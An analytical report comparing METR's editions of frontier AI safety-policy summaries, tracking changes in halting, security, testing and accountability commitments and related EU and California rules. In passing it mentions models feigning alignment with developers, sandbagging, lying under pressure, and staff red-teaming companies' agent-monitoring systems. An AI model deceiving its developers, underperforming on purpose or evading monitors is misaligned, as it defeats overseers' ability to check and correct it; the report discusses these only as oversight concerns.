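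OpenAI's part of this element also grew, although the company's policy had not changed. METR now described OpenAI's internal structure, in which a Preparedness team does the research, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, unless the board overrules it. It also added a description of the safety drills that the advisory group is to call for at least once a year. These are meant to prepare the company for fast-moving emergencies, including by testing its response against commercial pressure. The August excerpt already included OpenAI's promise of independent audits, which had no fixed schedule.

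METR added a reference to "internal governance mechanisms" to its definition of accountability, which had previously covered only external oversight. This makes the element less useful for judging independent scrutiny, since a company can now add many accountability measures without giving outsiders any more power. Google DeepMind was still only "exploring" how to involve outsiders.

### Changing the policy and the emergency clause

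In August, METR quoted a clause allowing Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency". The example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe, when AI could help with defence. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

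METR's November edition does not include the clause and instead quotes Anthropic's new procedure for changing its policy. Under that procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to publish each change before it takes effect and record it in a changelog.

Anthropic removed the clause from its policy but put a broader exception in a footnote to the passage METR quotes. The footnote applies if another AI developer passes a capability threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" because its own models would add little to the overall risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for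 regulation to the US government.

The old exception was for an emergency in which AI might help stop a dangerous actor, but the new one could apply to an ordinary commercial rival, and Anthropic would not have to consult a government before lowering its safeguards. The new exception is also in tension with a footnote in the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic refused to count other companies' language models when measuring the risk from its own, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Anthropic did not include the new exception in its list of notable changes, and METR's excerpt omits the footnote.

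## The 2025 editions: twelve companies, new laws and later policy changes

In March 2025, METR added nine companies to the three covered in its 2024 editions: Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. According to the links in the March edition, Cohere's policy dates from February 2025 and xAI's, still a draft, from 20 February, so METR could not have included either in November 2024. Magic's policy was older, and METR moved it out of the footnotes and compared it on the same terms as the rest.

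By this time four more companies had joined the sixteen that made the Seoul commitments. As of December 2025, METR's index of company policies listed six of the twenty signatories as having published no safety framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's comparison therefore leaves out these eight companies.

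### The new method

METR wanted to know whether the nine new policies had the components it had found in the first three. It kept its 2024 headings but split the one on halting in two, for a total of nine elements. It also added a table showing which policies contain each element.

The split is based on the difference between the danger of letting people use a model and the danger of merely possessing it. METR adds that developers can detect and address some problems, such as a model pretending to share its developers' aims, only during training.

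Amazon, for example, promises not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot adequately mitigate, but METR found no promise to stop developing such a model. Amazon would have counted in full under the single heading used in 2024.

Of the 108 possible entries in the March table (twelve policies times nine elements), METR marked 84 as present. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all nine elements each, which is unsurprising because METR derived the headings from their policies. The nine newcomers account for the other 57 entries out of a possible 81. Sorting METR's table by company gives the following picture:

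| Company | Elements in March 2025 | Missing in March 2025 | Elements in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 9 | None | 9 |
| Microsoft | 9 | None | 9 |
| Meta | 8 | Test frequency | 9 |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development | 8 |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, elicitation | 7 |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, elicitation | 5 |
| xAI | 5 | Halting deployment, halting development, elicitation, accountability | 6 |
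| Cohere | 3 | All except weight security, accountability and updating | 4 |
| Nvidia | 3 | All except weight security, deployment mitigations and updating | 5 |

Only G42 and Microsoft matched the original three in March. Cohere and Nvidia came last, partly because, as METR notes, both companies emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophe. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, is concerned with risks to those customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs.

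A missing entry does not always mean that a company has made no such promise. Magic says that if its tests reveal dangerous abilities, it will require safeguards before making a model widely available. METR quotes this under deployment mitigations but does not credit Magic with a condition for halting deployment. It does credit Naver with one, based on a promise that is hard to distinguish from Magic's, that it should deploy a system only if its safeguards have proven effective.

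Some of the newcomers also borrowed from the earlier policies. Naver aims to test its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold, the same two figures Google DeepMind used in 2024. METR offers to help companies considering a policy and has written example drafts, which it calls illustrative. The overlap among twelve companies is therefore no better evidence of independent agreement than the earlier overlap among three.

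In March 2025, METR corrected its account of the threats the companies were guarding against. It cut its list of common threat models from four to three (biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research) and moved autonomous replication to a second list of dangers that only some companies evaluate. Calling automated AI research a common threat model is still generous, since only six of the twelve policies cover it, according to METR's own table of threat models.

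### From 84 entries to 89

METR issued its next edition on 9 December 2025, with the same twelve companies and nine elements. The totals rose slightly:

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 | Companies added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | None |
| Model weight security | 11 | 11 | None |
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | 12 | Cohere added |
| Halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
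| Halting development | 7 | 8 | Nvidia added |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | 7 | None |
| Test frequency | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI removed |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 | xAI and Nvidia added |
| Updating the policy | 12 | 12 | None |
| Total | 84 | 89 | Six added, one removed |

For the most part, this does not reflect companies filling gaps in their policies. In December, METR still quoted Cohere and Meta describing their documents as first versions, so their new entries almost certainly come from METR's rereading of the same text. Cohere's entry is based on a list of filters, classifiers and human checks for unsafe outputs. Meta's is based on a statement that it tests a first checkpoint (a saved copy of a model in training) and tests further if the model performs well enough. METR defines this element as "concrete timelines" for when and how often to test, but Meta gives no interval.

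Nvidia's two additions probably have the same explanation. The later edition repeats word for word the passages on weight security and deployment that METR quoted in March, from the same page of Nvidia's document. The new entries come from passages a few pages later.

xAI is the exception, because it had replaced its draft with a finished policy. The draft contained placeholders, such as a pass mark of "X% (e.g. 15%)" on a virology test. In the finished policy, xAI sets two actual conditions for deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. METR now counts these as conditions for halting deployment. It also credits xAI with accountability, but no longer with a commitment on test frequency.

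That leaves xAI with a net gain of one entry. The other four extra entries seem to reflect how METR read the policies, so the rise from 84 to 89 is very weak evidence of change in the industry.

Both 2025 editions also restore the introduction to Anthropic's passage on cyberattacks, which the November 2024 excerpt left out. That introduction makes clear that Anthropic had set no threshold for cyberattacks. But in December METR added "Cyber Operations" to Anthropic's entry in the table of threat models, even though the quoted passage had not changed. A reader who consults only the table could conclude that Anthropic had set a threshold.

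### Presence and strength

An entry in METR's table shows that a policy addresses a topic, but not how much the company has promised. METR gives each policy that addresses halting development one entry, though the promises vary widely. G42 says that it must pause further work on a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the security level the model needs. Nvidia mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but doesn't say what would make a pause necessary.

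Meta's promise is somewhere in between. The company says it will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios it has listed and it cannot mitigate the risk. If a rival's model already gave attackers the same help, Meta might argue that its own model did not "uniquely" enable the scenario.

A company's policy can also change without changing its entries in the table. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both issued new versions of their policies between March and December, and METR marked both as having every element before and after.

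OpenAI gave up its ceiling of "medium" post-mitigation risk for deployment. Under version 2, it doesn't deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. The company's leadership still makes the final decision, which can include accepting any remaining risk. The old rule also depended on OpenAI's own ratings, but an outsider could compare a published rating with the ceiling, and it is harder to check whether a risk is small enough. OpenAI's wording on development is still firm. It will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards for models at its "Critical" level.

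In March, METR quoted Google DeepMind as saying that its response to a dangerous model "may involve" putting deployment or development on hold. The December excerpt does not mention a hold and instead gives examples of when a model that has reached a CCL poses an acceptable risk. One requirement is that the weights have the recommended level of security, or security the company considers adequate for another reason, such as matching that of other models with similar capabilities. Like the exception in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, this could let weak security elsewhere in the industry justify weak security at Google DeepMind.

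Google DeepMind also tightened its safety case requirements. In the version METR quoted in March, the company had to approve a safety case before making a model generally available. The newer version also requires this before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches a CCL for machine learning research. This matters because a model could speed up AI research without leaving the company. The change doesn't affect METR's table, because Google DeepMind already had an entry for deployment mitigations.

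Test schedules became less specific at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As of December 2025, METR's excerpts no longer include the twofold and sixfold compute triggers. OpenAI ties its tests mainly to deployments, including every frontier model it plans to release. Google DeepMind ties its tests mainly to first releases and to later versions with meaningful new capabilities. Of the original three companies, only Anthropic still has numerical triggers in the excerpts. Microsoft, a newcomer, promises a preliminary assessment at least every six months.

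The accountability total is the most misleading. METR lists all twelve companies in December, but its definition includes internal governance, so Nvidia qualifies with a passage about the roles of its own risk teams and interviews with its engineers. OpenAI's commitment to outside scrutiny became more conditional. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said that qualified third parties "will" audit its evaluations. Under version 2, OpenAI will work with third parties to evaluate a model "when available and feasible" if it decides that the deployment warrants deeper testing.

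The same security level number can mean different things at different companies. Google DeepMind now takes its security levels from a RAND report on protecting model weights, where level 2 is meant to stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals. G42's level 2 is much stricter and should make theft highly unlikely even by a state-sponsored organisation.

METR does not claim that its table measures any of this. In a footnote to the December edition, METR calls the report "descriptive, not prescriptive" and says the report does not represent its recommendations. In the introduction to both 2025 editions, METR also warns that some policies differ substantially. For criticism of the policies themselves, METR refers readers of its index to *Can Preparedness Frameworks Pull Their Weight?*, an article from the Federation of American Scientists. According to METR's summary, the article criticizes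 the frameworks for vague risk thresholds and mitigations that are not cautious enough.

METR's table doesn't fully support some of its generalisations. The summary of each 2025 edition still contains a sentence from 2024 about the accountability aims of "all three policies". METR also repeats its 2024 conclusion about commitments to halt, although Cohere has no entry under either of the table's headings on halting.

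### The EU code and California's law

The largest addition in December was a set of passages headed "relevant regulatory guidance". After the company excerpts for each of the nine elements, METR quotes the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign. It also quotes California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) for every element except halting development and capability elicitation.

The two texts differ most on halting. Signatories to the EU code commit to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon won't be, the company must act on them before going ahead. The SB 53 passage that METR places under halting deployment is much weaker. It requires a large developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it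 doesn't require the developer to stop.

SB 53 requires large developers to "implement" and "comply with" the frameworks they publish, which makes the objection about strength matter more in practice. The law presumably lets the state enforce a promise to pause under a stated condition, whereas a promise to pause "when necessary" leaves the company far more room.

The law also covers smaller disasters than some companies' definitions of catastrophe did. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's 2023 policy used "catastrophe" to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

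Several of the other passages turn practices that companies had described voluntarily into specific duties:

- Elicitation: under the EU code, testers must use state-of-the-art methods to avoid underestimating a model, including when the model deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging).
- Timing: signatories update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. In California, large developers send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.
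- Accountability: SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reports.
- Updating: both texts call for a review of the framework about once a year. A developer in California must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Signatories to the EU code keep a changelog, as Anthropic had already promised to do in 2024.

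Readers can now compare a company's promise with the matching rule, which they could not do with the 2024 editions. METR warns against treating a gap between the two as a violation. METR may have missed a relevant passage, the company may fall outside the rule's scope or have separate compliance documents, or the rule may not yet be in force.

### Policy changes in 2026

The December 2025 edition seems to be the latest. METR's *Updates*, an incomplete list of its posts through 5 November 2026, includes no later edition.

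At least one of the policies in that edition has since changed in a way that affects the table. METR quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which has the same terms for interim measures, withdrawing models and pausing training that Anthropic introduced in October 2024. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause, so METR's excerpts no longer reflect Anthropic's current position on halting.

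The effect on the counts is less certain. If METR removed Anthropic from both halting entries, the December totals would fall from 9 to 8 for deployment and from 8 to 7 for development. But METR accepted Nvidia's single mention of a pause. By that standard, a policy could lose its main commitment and stay in the table if it still included some mention of stopping.

METR's 2026 posts focus more on individual companies than on comparing their policies. METR reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. In October, METR described a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies, which comparing published policies could not have revealed.
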